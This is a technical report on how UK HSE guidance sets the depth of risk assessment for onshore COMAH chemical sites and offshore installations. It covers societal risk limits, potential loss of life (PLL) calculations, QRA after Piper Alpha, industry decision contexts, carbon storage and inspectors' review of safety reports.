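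F(N) = f × M ÷ N

The potential loss of life (PLL), the expected number of deaths a year, is the sum of F(N) for every N from 1 to M. This works because an accident that kills three people counts once in F(1), once in F(2) and once in F(3). The estimate is therefore:

PLL ≈ f × M × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

Suppose a site's worst accident would kill 200 people and has a frequency of 1 in a million a year. The sum in brackets is 5.88, so the PLL is 0.000001 × 200 × 5.88, or about 0.00118 deaths a year, which is 1,180 deaths per million years. HSE set two limits for comparison. Below about 520 it might be satisfied with good practice alone, and above about 75,000 it regarded the societal risk as "uncomfortably high". The example is between the limits, fairly near the lower one, so the operator needs an ALARP argument specific to the site but probably not a full QRA.

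An inspector can't rely on this figure alone, because HSE accepted good practice as sufficient only if no person or group also faced a relatively high individual risk that was not ALARP. The earlier tanker example shows why. At the average site, the worst outcome was a fireball that killed 20 people 0.8 times in a million years. The formula turns this into a PLL of 58 per million years, but the full calculation gave 174 because small fires are more frequent than a slope of −1 implies. On that slope, fires that kill at least two people would happen 8 times in a million years, but at this site they happen 80 times. Both PLLs are well under 520, yet a worker who attends every delivery has an individual risk of 1 in 12,500 a year, which is in the tolerable region and needs its own ALARP argument.

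The other weak point is the frequency of the worst accident, which the inspector still has to obtain. At the basic site, where hoses break ten times as often, the quick estimate for the same deliveries rises from 58 to 576 and crosses the lower limit. HSE warned of considerable uncertainty in the inputs and told inspectors to treat the result as an indication. The upper limit is 144 times the lower, so a tenfold error can't move a site from below the lower limit to above the upper one, but it can easily move a site across one of them.

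Operators can reduce the circularity by working in rounds. HSE described a procedure that some already used:

1. Identify every major accident and judge roughly, in words, how significant each one is.
2. Choose a representative set, then refine the estimates of how far the effects reach, how likely they are and how many people they would kill or injure.
3. Plot the results on a matrix or graph, with suitable margins of error, and divide it into the three regions of risk.
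4. Act immediately on anything intolerable. Among the accidents in the tolerable region, take one band of severity at a time and start with the most frequent.
5. Look for further measures, adopt them unless the cost is grossly disproportionate, and repeat the process for less severe accidents.

With this approach, an operator does not have to choose the right depth at the start, because each round shows where more detail is needed. The operator may also spread the work over several years. HSE suggested examining the representative set first, then the remaining accidents in a rolling programme before the next safety report.

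### Deriving the two limits

HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people is its only published figure for societal risk at a major industrial site. As Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, point out, a single point is not enough to define a line. HSE therefore assumed a slope of −1 again and drew the line through the point:

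F(N) = 50 × (1/5,000) ÷ N = 0.01 ÷ N

It assumed that the boundary of the broadly acceptable region was 100 times lower, at F(N) = 0.0001 ÷ N. The two lines give these yearly frequencies:

| Deaths (N or more) | Uncomfortably high above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
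| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

To turn a line into a single PLL, the analyst adds up F(N) as before. On the upper line this comes to:

PLL = 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

The sum grows as M increases, so the PLL depends on where the line stops. HSE printed its limits without a unit or the largest toll it had assumed, but the tolls can be reconstructed. With a largest toll of 1,000, the sum is 7.485 and the upper PLL is 0.0749 deaths a year, or 74,900 per million years. With a largest toll of 100, the sum is 5.187 and the PLL on the lower line is 0.000519 deaths a year, or 519 per million years. Rounded, these match HSE's limits of 75,000 and 520.

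The different tolls also explain why the limits are 144 times apart when the lines are only 100 times apart. If HSE had used a toll of 1,000 for both, the lower limit would have been about 750.

Hirst and Carter used the same slope, but the tolls given here come from the arithmetic, not from them. A second pair of limits, about 500,000 and 2,000, provides an independent test. HSE gave these for an older index that weighted large accidents more than in proportion to their death tolls. If the index multiplies each accident's frequency by its toll raised to the power 1.4, largest tolls of 1,000 and 100 give about 520,000 and 1,900, so one exponent reproduces both of HSE's rounded figures. HSE later preferred the plain PLL because research had questioned the extra weighting.

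If every site has the same PLL limit, the limit is too generous for sites whose largest death toll is well below 1,000. For example, a site whose worst accident kills 50 people once in 5,000 years is on the boundary of what HSE tolerates. Its PLL on the assumed slope is 0.01 × 4.5, or 45,000 per million years. That is well below the limit of 75,000, so an inspector looking only at the PLL would place the site inside the tolerable region. An inspector can avoid this error by also checking the worst accident directly against the line.

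Operators can make a similar mistake with their own targets. The line covers all the accidents at a site together, so if ten accidents could each kill 50 people, an equal share of the limit for each is 1 in 50,000 a year. Stanley and colleagues also found companies that mixed the criteria for individual and societal risk. Some, for example, wrongly tightened the individual limit tenfold because ten people were exposed. The tolerable risk to one person does not depend on how many others share it.

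HSE was less clear about what should follow from a high societal risk. In SPC/Permissioning/37, it said it would not enforce improvements on the grounds of societal risk alone, but hoped that operators would adopt cheap measures voluntarily and choose safer designs when replacing old plant. In the companion circular, though, HSE told inspectors to consider individual and societal risk separately and to require any measure that was reasonably practicable on either ground. Under the first policy, a site with a high societal risk but low individual risks might have to produce a long analysis without having to act on it.

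### A closer estimate for toxic gases

ARICOMAH tends to overestimate the frequency of the worst case when the wind carries a release in one direction and the possible toll is large. Fowler and colleagues found that it did so consistently, and by more as the toll grew. This is tolerable in a first check because it leads to too much analysis rather than too little. It is more serious when an operator is deciding whether a particular safety measure is worth buying.

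QuickFN produces most of an FN curve from a fraction of the usual data. Its developers began with full calculations for two typical plants, one using chlorine and the other hydrogen fluoride, and then removed accident scenarios in up to 16 trials for each plant. Only 5 of the 51 scenarios for the chlorine plant and 12 of the 69 for the hydrogen fluoride plant were needed to keep the curves almost the same for death tolls above a tenth of the maximum. For smaller tolls, the developers extended the curve with the usual slope of −1, which gave frequencies that were somewhat too low.

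All five remaining chlorine scenarios were failures of a storage vessel. Releases from tanker deliveries and pipework barely affected the high-fatality end of the curve, although they can still kill people working nearby. An inspector can therefore use QuickFN to judge how deep an assessment should go, but an operator should not use its short list to decide which accidents to prevent.

The shortcut worked poorly for a plant handling flammable gas. Fowler and colleagues thought this was probably because fires and explosions generally reach less far than toxic clouds. The largest toll is then much lower and many different accidents come close to it, so the analyst has to include most of them.

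Both methods also depend on an honest estimate of the largest death toll. HSE allows operators to report casualties in bands, such as 20 to 100 or 100 to 500 deaths, but has noticed that they tend to pick the lower band. An operator that expects between 50 and 150 deaths from an accident may report it in the 20 to 100 band. At a frequency of 1 in a million a year, 100 deaths gives a PLL of 519 per million years, just inside the broadly acceptable region, while 150 deaths gives about 840, which is outside it. Choosing the lower band could therefore spare the operator from making a site-specific ALARP argument.

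### Whisky, petroleum gas and chlorine

HSE has separate guides for inspectors on several substances, including chlorine, petroleum gas and whisky in maturation warehouses. It does not set a fixed depth of assessment for any of them. For both chlorine and petroleum gas, for example, HSE says that the extent of the information required depends on proportionality. However, the depth usually differs between substances because they differ greatly in how far they can do harm.

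The sites below are invented. The worst accident at each has a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, so only the toll varies. The last column is a judgement based on HSE's general rule.

| Site | Largest toll | Approximate PLL per million years | Likely depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisky warehouse with few staff and no close neighbours | 3 | 55 | Qualitative, with a simple estimate of how far the heat of a fire reaches |
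| Petroleum gas depot near houses | 50 | 2,250 | Semi-quantitative, with calculations for the main accidents |
| Chlorine works near a town | 500 | 34,000 | Quantified, including an FN curve |
| Chlorine store in a remote place | 5 | 114 | Qualitative or semi-quantitative |

A whisky warehouse can hold enough flammable spirit to put it in the upper tier, but the heat of a fire mainly threatens people close by. Good practice on storage, ignition sources and drainage deals with much of the danger. Operators used to have little data on how large pools of spirit burn, and the available figures risked exaggerating the harm. For HSE's *Measurements of burning rate and radiative heat transfer for pools of ethanol*, fire specialists burned pools of ethanol-water mixtures and waste whisky, up to 16 square metres in area. HSE expected the results to lead to lower estimates of harm. Such research, done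 once for a whole industry, can let many sites justify a simpler assessment.

The depth of assessment varies more for petroleum gas sites. A small store that follows a recognised code, far from any houses, may need only a qualitative assessment. The operator of a large depot near houses has to consider a drifting gas cloud that ignites, or a vessel that bursts in a fire and produces a fireball. The operator would normally calculate how far the effects of these events reach and at least place their frequencies in bands. HSE adds that few safety reports need to quantify human reliability, so even a fairly deep assessment can treat some subjects qualitatively.

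At a chlorine works near a town, much of the difficulty lies in estimating the consequences. The number of deaths depends on the wind direction, how quickly the gas disperses and how many people are indoors. For their full calculations, Fowler and colleagues used four types of weather and mapped the population over a square 30 kilometres across. A single worst-case death toll can't represent so many outcomes, so an FN curve is more suitable. The remote store in the table contains the same gas, but its PLL is below 520 because only five people are within reach. An inspector would still have to check the individual risk to those five.

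The usual depth for a substance can also change after an accident. In its guide for highly flammable liquids, HSE says that good practice will usually be enough at low-hazard sites. But it treats petrol as a special case because of the petrol vapour explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in December 2005, which badly damaged premises outside the site. Inspectors had to consult HSE's specialists about petrol while HSE prepared a new policy.

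### Screening for environmental harm

All these estimates concern harm to people. The environment agencies separately judge the risk to rivers, groundwater, soil and wildlife, and a site that needs little analysis of the risk to people may need a great deal of analysis of the risk to the environment. For example, if a whisky warehouse in open country caught fire, every worker might escape, but spirit and contaminated firefighting water could run into a river and kill fish for miles.

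The main method comes from the Chemical and Downstream Oil Industries Forum (CDOIF), in which companies, trade unions and regulators work together. CDOIF's *Environmental Risk Tolerability for COMAH Establishments* states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the law, though inspectors may refer to it when judging whether an operator complies. CDOIF describes the method as a framework and a way of screening.

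The operator first identifies what the site could damage, such as a particular river or protected habitat, which the guidance calls a receptor. It then considers how severe the harm would be, how far it would spread and how long it would last. Duration has to form part of the severity because the environment has no common measure of harm as simple as the death toll for accidents to people. A spill that kills fish for one season is less serious than one that contaminates groundwater for decades. If no accident could do enough damage to count as a major accident to the environment, the operator can explain why and stop. Otherwise it estimates how often serious harm would happen and places the risk in one of three regions, much as it does for risks to people.

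The competent authority's guidance on environmental measures, published by the Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA), gives frequency thresholds for each receptor. These apply to the whole site, and the thresholds for a single accident scenario are lower. If the limit for serious harm to one river is 1 in 10,000 a year and five tanks could each pollute it, each tank's equal share is 1 in 50,000 a year. An operator that compared each tank separately with the full limit could accept five times the risk to the river that the limit allows. SEPA's guidance also gives typical disproportion factors for environmental risk, which help determine how much an operator should be willing to spend on reducing it.

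In the screening, operators still use government guidance from 1999 to define a major accident to the environment. HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators* lists that document as out of date and due for replacement, though still useful. CDOIF wrote its guideline to help people apply the 1999 definitions, not to replace them.

### The withdrawn circular and current guidance

HSE has marked SPC/Permissioning/37 as withdrawn without giving a date or a reason. Stanley and colleagues date the circular to 2012 and treated it as current in 2018. HSE's circular on extent and severity, last updated in February 2024, refers inspectors to SPC/Permissioning/37 for more detail. HSE last updated the withdrawn page on 30 January 2026, so it had withdrawn the circular by then. It updated the companion circular on the same day, and probably withdrew both together on or shortly before that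 date.

The general rule still appears in other documents. HSE's current list for COMAH operators includes the safety report assessment manual for the 2015 regulations and the older guides for whisky warehouses and for substances such as chlorine and petroleum gas. In the manual's chapter on mechanical engineering, HSE says that the depth of the operator's analysis should be proportionate to the site's hazards and risks, so inspectors can still ask for more analysis at more dangerous sites.

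The numerical limits have weaker support. HSE's criterion of 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year still stands, because it comes from *Reducing risks, protecting people*. The slope of −1 is a common assumption that any analyst may make. But the lower line and the PLL limits of 520 and 75,000 came from the withdrawn circular, and HSE's current list includes no direct replacement for it. Chemical Industry Journal's *New CDOIF Risk Assessment Guidance is coming* reported that an industry guideline on harm to people was in consultation and due for publication later in 2026.

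An operator can still use the old limits for a first estimate, but it now has to defend them as its own choice. In practice it may have little freedom to choose others because, according to Stanley and colleagues, companies with their own criteria usually have to show that these are at least as strict as the ones in *Reducing risks, protecting people*.

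## How the depth is set for an offshore installation

The offshore safety case regime relied heavily on QRA for more than a decade after it began. HSE moved to a graded approach only after seeing how companies used the calculations.

### Piper Alpha and the case for calculation

On 6 July 1988, hydrocarbon liquid leaked from a temporary fitting on the Piper Alpha oil and gas platform in the North Sea, vaporised and exploded. The fires spread until high-pressure gas pipelines burst and fed them, at first with several hundred kilograms of fuel a second. The disaster killed 165 workers from the platform and two rescuers. Pape (1992), then head of HSE's offshore safety analysis branch, noted in *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* that most of the victims died from fumes in the accommodation block. Many might have survived if they had known how long the block would last and had a protected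 way out.

Lord Cullen's inquiry heard evidence from QRA specialists, and he concluded that QRA would help companies make decisions about offshore safety. He reasoned that many people live and work on each installation, that the risks are relatively high, and that the installations are large enough to justify the cost of the analysis. He also thought that offshore installations differed less from one another than hazardous sites on land did.

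Cullen mostly left open where companies should use QRA. The exception was the temporary refuge, a protected place where people gather in an emergency and decide whether to fight the fire, wait or leave. He recommended that companies use QRA in the safety case to show that the refuge and its escape routes met an acceptance standard. Under HSE's draft guidance, the refuge should fail less than once in 1,000 years, where failure meant that conditions inside became deadly before people had time to gather, decide and get away. The company had to allow at least an hour for this.

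A company could not show that it met this criterion without calculating a frequency. Suppose gas reaches the refuge's ventilation intake once in 50 years, and the dampers that should shut it out fail 1 time in 50. Suppose also that a fire too severe for the refuge's design occurs once in 500 years, and that 1 in 10 of these makes the refuge uninhabitable within the hour. The frequency of failure is then:

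(1/50 × 1/50) + (1/500 × 1/10) = 0.0004 + 0.0002 = 0.0006 a year

The refuge meets the criterion. If the dampers fail 1 time in 20 instead, the total rises to 0.0012 and it does not.

For the rest of the installation, HSE suggested QRA wherever it was reasonably practicable. Pape accepted that a partial calculation would sometimes be enough, and that tried and tested engineering standards might be better in some areas. Few companies used these alternatives. The 1992 regulations, which came into effect on 31 May 1993, required "suitable and sufficient" QRA for certain measures to protect people, but the industry decided to use it for everything.

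### Why HSE turned away from routine QRA

For HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies. Most thought that QRA had made their approach to risk more systematic, and many had used it to rank risks or find new ones. Some doubted the value of a single PLL figure for a whole installation. Companies often contracted out the QRA even when they wrote the rest of the safety case themselves, usually because they lacked the expertise. One manager complained of having to produce separate safety cases for installations of identical design.

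By 1995 HSE's assessors had received about 250 safety cases. *HSE Assessment of Explosion Risk Analysis in Offshore Safety Cases* (Brighton, Feamley and Brearley, 1995) describes the technical faults they found in the explosion analyses. Some companies had analysed only leaks from fairly large holes, without showing that smaller leaks were harmless. In a typical analysis 90% of leaks are small, 9% medium and 1% large, so counting only the large ones leaves out 99% of leaks. Some companies also had to raise their predicted leak rates after comparing them with what had happened on the platform.

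The most damaging criticism was that companies increasingly used QRA to justify leaving out safeguards, which was the opposite of what the law intended. Whewell, a former director of HSE's Offshore Division, describes this in a personal account, *Quantified Risk Assessment (QRA) the HSE offshore experience*. Once a company had an "acceptable" overall figure for its installation, it had little reason to look for improvements. Two experts could reach different conclusions from the same data, so a company could also get the answer it wanted. The studies took a great deal of effort at both the companies and HSE, and the workforce could not easily read or contribute to them.

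HSE could not solve this just by telling everyone to use simpler methods. Brighton and colleagues cited a design for which a fairly simple model predicted an explosion pressure of 0.5 bar. A more detailed model, which included small obstructions such as pipework and cable trays, predicted 3 bar, with a local peak of 6 bar. Walls designed using the simple model's result would have been designed for a sixth of the pressure that the detailed model predicted.

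HSE reduced its emphasis on QRA in stages. It removed the numerical refuge criterion from its guidance. HSE's *Marine risk assessment* (2001), which mainly covers mobile installations, encouraged companies to make more use of qualitative and semi-quantitative techniques. In its general guidance on ALARP, last updated in 2003, HSE emphasised good practice and deliberately did not mention QRA. New safety case regulations in 2005 dropped the specific legal requirement for QRA.

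HSE has abandoned the single frequency that every refuge had to meet, but companies still have to show that their refuge will work. According to HSE's *Modelling smoke and gas ingress into offshore temporary refuges*, a refuge needs a defined standard for surviving a major accident, including smoke and toxic gas getting in.

Whewell considers the change a success and reports that the industry welcomed it. But he led the division responsible for offshore safety, and he gives no figures showing that companies fitted more safeguards afterwards. His account is better evidence of why HSE changed its policy than of whether the new policy made platforms safer.

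### Offshore Information Sheet 3/2006

HSE set out the graded approach in *Guidance on risk assessment for offshore installations*, its Offshore Information Sheet 3/2006. In a passage that Whewell quotes, HSE acknowledged that detailed QRA had improved the industry's understanding of risk. Now that this understanding was more mature, companies should concentrate on assessments that add value, such as comparisons of possible safety measures, and stop buying "off-the-shelf" studies from contractors. Every assessment should help the company decide whether it could reduce the risk further. Money for a routine study that cannot do this would be better spent on safeguards.

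In the sheet, the depth depends on the level of risk and on the complexity of the problem or the difficulty of the decision. These can vary independently. If a pipe carrying high-pressure gas has corroded below the thickness that its design code allows, the risk may be high but the decision is easy, because the operator has to repair or replace the pipe. Choosing between two layouts for a new processing deck can be hard even if both are fairly safe, because one may have a lower risk of fire but a higher risk of explosion.

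The duty holder reaches the right depth by going round a loop:

1. It assesses the hazard qualitatively and compares its controls with good practice.
2. It asks whether the result is good enough to decide if more needs doing.
3. If so, it makes the decision and stops.
4. If not, it moves to a semi-quantitative assessment and asks again, and calculates the risk fully only if the question is still open.

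This avoids some of the circularity in the onshore rule, because an offshore duty holder only has to recognise that it cannot yet decide. But a company that doesn't want to buy a safeguard may be too quick to say it has enough information. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), written by the industry's trade association, contains a useful check, which is that the gap between the estimated risk and the tolerability limit has to be significantly larger than the uncertainty in the estimate. A worker's estimated risk of 1 in 2,000 a year is below the limit of 1 in 1,000, but if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, the true risk might be 1 in 200. The company would then have to go round the loop again or take precautions.

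HSE also listed factors that affect how sophisticated an assessment should be. Oil & Gas UK considers the key factor to be whether the assessment can distinguish between the options. A risk matrix works well for ordinary workplace risks, where there is seldom enough accurate data for a calculation to show a difference between precautions. But it is too coarse to justify leaving out an expensive valve that protects the whole platform.

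HSE gave different starting points for different types of installation, so a duty holder does not always have to begin the loop at the bottom. A large integrated platform has drilling, processing and living quarters on one structure, so a fire in one area can spread to the others. The duty holder can therefore expect to need QRA for at least some of its hazards. An unattended installation usually has less equipment and exposes people only during visits, so a simpler assessment is a reasonable start. For a standard design, the duty holder can begin with the established standards and concentrate on how its own installation differs. This partly answers the manager who had to write separate safety cases for identical installations.

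HSE made an exception for obviously extreme risks, which the duty holder should act on without waiting for a calculation. For example, if a supporting leg has cracked and a storm is coming, estimating the yearly frequency of collapse would delay the evacuation.

### The industry's three decision contexts

Oil & Gas UK bases the depth of assessment on the decision being made rather than on the installation. Its framework, which replaced a 1999 version, sorts decisions into three contexts, although the association stresses that these are points on a continuum.

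| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Normal and well understood | New to the company or the area, or infrequent | New and unproven, or a first use |
| Good practice | Well defined | Poorly defined, or met by more than one option | None for the activity as a whole |
| Risk | Well understood, with little uncertainty | Some uncertainty, but established methods and data can deal with it | Significant uncertainty, unproven methods or disagreement among experts |
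| Outside interest | Little | Some, perhaps with local media attention | Strong, perhaps with national media attention or objections from pressure groups |
| Usual basis for the decision | Good practice | Good practice and engineering risk assessment | Both of these and a precautionary approach |

Good practice is the minimum in all three contexts. Engineering risk assessment ranges from fire models to a full QRA with a comparison of costs and benefits. In a precautionary approach, the company replaces uncertain analysis with cautious assumptions, and may have to adopt a measure whose cost appears grossly disproportionate. It should consider the worst accident that could realistically happen, but can ignore hypothetical hazards for which there is no evidence.

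The framework also differs from HSE's two dimensions by including outside interest. Two decisions with the same risk and complexity could therefore get different amounts of analysis because one has attracted press attention. That is hard to justify if the only aim is to prevent deaths, but easier to defend as a safeguard against overconfidence, since Oil & Gas UK expects outside interest to make the process more rigorous or more cautious. Nothing in the framework allows a company to fall below good practice when there is no outside interest.

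One example of a context B decision is whether to fit a subsea isolation valve. An operator planned to connect a new well to an existing platform through a pipeline 8 kilometres long. If the pipe broke near the platform, a valve on the seabed could stop most of the pipeline's contents from feeding a fire. Some short North Sea pipelines have these valves and others do not, so the operator could not decide from good practice alone.

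The operator next modelled the consequences and found that a flame could reach the underside of the temporary refuge and the nearby lifeboats. This showed that the valve might help, but not whether it was worth the cost. The platform's existing individual risk was 1 in 3,300 a year and the pipeline without a valve would add 1 in 25,000, so the total would stay in the tolerable region with or without the valve. The operator carried out a QRA, using past failures of similar pipes and allowing for how quickly workers could shut the valves at the well. The QRA and a cost-benefit analysis together showed that the valve was reasonably practicable.

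An added risk of death of 1 in 25,000 a year may be enough to justify a major piece of equipment. If 150 workers each faced that risk for 20 years, the expected number of deaths would be 150 × 1/25,000 × 20, or 0.12. At HSE's current value of £2,264,000 for preventing a death, removing all of that risk is worth about £270,000, and the operator might have to spend several times as much before the cost became grossly disproportionate.

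### A platform that shut down

One of Oil & Gas UK's context C cases is close to HSE's exception for extreme risks. On a gas platform, a corroded caisson (a heavy vertical pipe that carried drainage into the sea) hung directly above the gas export pipeline. Two of the platform's 12 caissons had already failed in 20 years, and the operator had no inspection data for the parts of this one that worried it most. If the caisson fell and broke the pipeline, gas would surround the whole platform. An isolation valve might limit the release to about a minute, but the operator had no way to test it. If the valve failed, the gas would flow for more than an hour.

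The operator could not estimate the risk accurately, so it calculated a range. These are its figures for the case in which the valve fails and a fire kills everyone on board:

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the caisson fails in a year | 0.0083 | 0.056 |
| Chance that it then breaks the pipeline | 0.17 | 1 |
| Chance that the gas ignites | 0.1 | 1 |
| Share of the year a worker spends offshore | 0.4 | 0.4 |
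| Added individual risk per year | 0.00006 | 0.022 |

The last row is the product of the four above it. The lower failure rate comes from dividing two failures by 240 caisson-years (12 caissons over 20 years). The higher one assumes that the caissons were weak enough to fail only in the last three years. Together, the uncertainties make the highest estimate about 400 times the lowest.

HSE's upper limit for a worker's risk is 0.001 a year. The highest estimate is 22 times that limit, while the lowest is well below it even after adding the platform's existing risk of 0.00031. The operator judged that the risk was very probably intolerable and shut the platform down, although it could have used the lowest figures to justify continuing.

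The possible death toll made the decision clearer. The platform normally had 76 people on board, but the operator planned to bring a floating hotel alongside for maintenance work, raising the number to 300. Even on the lowest figures, an accident that killed all 300 would happen about once in 7,000 years. That is more frequent than the limit of once in 30,000 years for 300 deaths, taken from the line HSE once used to screen chemical sites.

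The calculation was probably more useful for deciding how to restart. The operator proposed to inspect the caisson and fit a restraint to stop it falling, and assumed that each would fail 1 time in 10. If the two are independent, they reduce the risk a hundredfold, so the highest estimate drops from 0.022 to 0.00022. Adding the existing risk gives 0.00053, which is below the limit. But if the floating hotel was present and the isolation valve did not work, the chance of a very large number of deaths was still too high by the company's standard, so the operator had to find out more about the valve before the maintenance work could go ahead as planned.

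### How this differs from the rule on land

For a chemical site, HSE bases the depth of a risk assessment mainly on how bad the worst accident could be and how much risk remains. Complexity still matters, since a refinery has more to analyse than a storage depot, but HSE does not treat it as a separate factor.

The difference makes sense because worst-case death tolls vary less offshore. A whisky warehouse may threaten three people and a chlorine works several hundred, so the worst-case toll quickly separates sites that need different treatment. On almost any crewed platform, the worst accident could kill everyone on board, and few or no members of the public live nearby. Screening platforms by death toll would therefore mostly sort them by crew size. Complexity helps to distinguish a familiar design from one where nobody yet knows how a fire would spread.

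The onshore rule would benefit from the same distinction. A remote chemical plant with a new process might threaten only five people and pass an initial screening, even though its operator understands the hazard poorly. Under the offshore approach, the unfamiliar process would itself be a reason for a deeper assessment.

### Whether the 2006 sheet still applies

HSE wrote the sheet with the 2005 regulations in mind, but its *Fire, explosion and risk assessment* page still offered it as guidance for managers and engineers in February 2024. In October 2025, HSE (2025) announced that it had updated its offshore website and removed obsolete or duplicated information. The new list of guidance, HSE's *Offshore topics*, still included the sheet in July 2026, with no note that HSE had withdrawn or archived it.

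That list is weak evidence that HSE regards the sheet as current, because several older information sheets that HSE now keeps in an archive at The National Archives also appear in the main list without any mark. The archive's index has no entries for 2006, so it doesn't show whether the sheet is current either. The safest reading is that duty holders can still use the method but should check it against the 2015 regulations. They also have the industry's framework, which Oil & Gas UK expected to remain valid when those regulations came in.

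### Carbon storage and hydrogen

Since the April 2026 extension of the offshore regulations, duty holders have had to apply this approach to installations with almost no operating history. HSE wrote the regulations mainly for oil and gas, and extended them before the planned carbon storage and hydrogen projects were fully operational. HSE (2026) explained in its response to the public consultation that it had to extrapolate the costs from existing data.

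Carbon dioxide doesn't burn, but it can cause a major accident. Storage projects handle it close to or above 74 bar and 31°C, where it behaves partly like a liquid. According to HSE's *Major hazard potential of carbon capture utilisation and storage*, if the pressure suddenly drops, the carbon dioxide expands violently, which can throw debris, and becomes very cold, which can make steel brittle. It can then collect near the ground or deck as a cold cloud that hides escape routes and suffocates people. HSE expects such accidents to be very unlikely if companies control the risks properly.

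The industry is still improving its models of how large releases spread, and its design standards for carbon dioxide are incomplete. HSE warns that standards for natural gas may not always be sufficient. In the industry's framework, these are signs of context C. A duty holder can't rely on good practice alone where it is incomplete, so it moves towards a deeper assessment.

A deeper assessment is difficult because it needs data. If major releases happen at random with frequency f, the chance of seeing none in T installation-years is e^(−fT). Suppose ten installations each run for five years without a major release. Those 50 installation-years rule out, with 95% confidence, only frequencies above about 3 ÷ 50, or 1 in 17 a year. Showing from experience alone, with the same confidence, that the frequency is below 1 in 1,000 a year would take about 3,000 installation-years without a major release.

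Analysts can partly avoid this problem by adding up the failure rates of individual valves, flanges and pumps, for which the oil and gas industry has long records. But Brighton and colleagues questioned using these general figures in unusual conditions, such as when sand wears away the pipes, and very cold carbon dioxide could raise similar doubts. A duty holder can still use a QRA to compare two designs, since an error that affects both equally will not change how they rank. It should be much more careful about using the same QRA to claim that the installation meets an absolute limit.

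Another option is to design for the worst release, whatever its frequency. Oil & Gas UK accepts this for explosions, where a structure that can withstand the highest possible pressure is safe however often explosions occur. For carbon dioxide, the duty holder would first need a reliable estimate of how far the worst cloud could spread. Until models can provide that estimate, the duty holder will have to assume a larger cloud and put more distance or stronger barriers between the equipment and the crew.

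Sometimes the law sets a fixed requirement instead of leaving the decision to a risk assessment. HSE proposed requiring emergency shutdown valves on the risers, the pipes that rise from the seabed to an installation, for every carbon dioxide pipeline at least 40 millimetres across. Nine respondents said the requirement should depend on risk, not on a fixed diameter. HSE decided to proceed, while noting that regulation should remain proportionate. A fixed rule will make some operators fit a valve that a good risk assessment would have shown to be unnecessary, but while the assessments are this uncertain, it also prevents operators from using a doubtful calculation to leave one out.

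## How inspectors judge whether an assessment goes deep enough

An inspector can enforce a fixed rule, such as the one for shutdown valves on carbon dioxide pipelines, simply by checking that the valve is there. Deciding whether an operator has analysed its risks deeply enough takes more judgement. For chemical sites, HSE's specialists apply the criteria listed in its safety report assessment manual. In *The Assessment of Technical Aspects of COMAH Safety Reports*, Evans describes how HSE tried out draft criteria on voluntarily submitted safety reports before the 1999 regulations came into force. HSE has since updated the manual but says that the content its assessors look for has not changed.

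### A first view of the site

At an existing site, an inspector meets the operator at least six months before a revised safety report is due, according to HSE's *Understanding COMAH*, an older guide for operators that is still on HSE's current list. They discuss what has changed since the last report and any corrections still outstanding. An operator that is unsure whether it needs to calculate accident frequencies can ask at this meeting, before it pays for the work.

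Several specialists then read the safety report. The "predictive" assessor reviews the operator's assessment of the risks to people. Others cover subjects such as mechanical engineering, control systems, human factors and emergency response. The environment agency deals with environmental harm.

The predictive assessor begins with a quick overview of the site, its surroundings, its controls and the largest number of people an accident could hurt. This is enough to form a first view on proportionality, which helps the assessor recognise what HSE calls "grossly insufficient information".

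Suppose the worst accident could kill 3 people at a whisky warehouse and 500 at a chlorine works, and both operators' reports call it "very unlikely" without giving a frequency. The assessor may accept the warehouse's report if the operator follows good practice and refers to past fires. The chlorine works' report has a major gap, because the assessor can't tell whether "very unlikely" means once in 10,000 years or once in a million years.

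HSE's *Mechanical Engineering Aspects of Safety Report Assessment*, a chapter of the current manual, calls proportionality "an iterative process both for an operator and an assessor", so the assessor's first view is provisional. The assessor faces the same circularity as the operator, because a report that overlooks the worst accident seems to need only a light check. HSE reduces this danger by requiring its assessors to apply the main criteria, including the one on identifying all potential major accidents, to every site.

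### Testing the report against the criteria

HSE's guide for highly flammable liquids has six main predictive criteria, ranging from how the operator uses risk assessment in its decisions to whether it has taken all measures necessary. The guide also has 15 more detailed criteria beneath these, which the assessor applies more or less rigorously depending on the site. For the simplest sites, where a comparison with recognised codes is enough, the assessor need not press the operator on the probability of each event. HSE says the criteria are not a "tick list", but assessors must record their reasons so that someone else can audit them.

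Under the first criterion, the assessor asks whether the operator has stated how it decides that a risk is tolerable, and whether it meets its own standard. A long calculation does not guarantee a pass, because the assessor also asks whether the operator uses risk assessment throughout its work or has done a few calculations just for the safety report. HSE advises looking for the answer in the company's accident prevention policy, since a consultant may have written the accident analysis. HSE also considers the tone of the report "a reliable indicator" of how well the operator understands risk assessment, which seems optimistic because a good consultant can also write in the right tone.

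Other specialists adjust the evidence they ask for in a similar way. A mechanical engineer may expect a refinery to have a full system of risk-based inspection, in which the equipment most likely to cause a serious accident gets the most attention, but HSE thinks this would rarely suit a simple chemical warehouse. The engineer may look for recognised standards on racking, packaging and sprinklers at a warehouse or whisky distillery, and for codes on pressure vessels, pipework, pumps and heat exchangers at a refinery. A company that uses its own design code has to show how it validated the code, and one that has followed no standard must explain how it knows the equipment is fit for purpose.

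Assessors work from samples. For electrical systems, HSE asks for documents that a well-run site should already have, such as a fault study for one typical high-voltage switchboard and one typical low-voltage switchboard. An operator that has to write these documents specially for the assessor has probably not been following good practice.

Under the current manual, the mechanical assessor marks each criterion as met, not met, not relevant or previously met. "Previously met" means that an earlier assessor recorded it as met. For a revised report, HSE tells predictive assessors to concentrate on the new material. This saves time, but it could let a shallow analysis go unchallenged for years after one lenient assessment. A frequency estimate that was acceptable when the site had no neighbours may be too rough once a housing estate is built beside it, even if the report has not changed.

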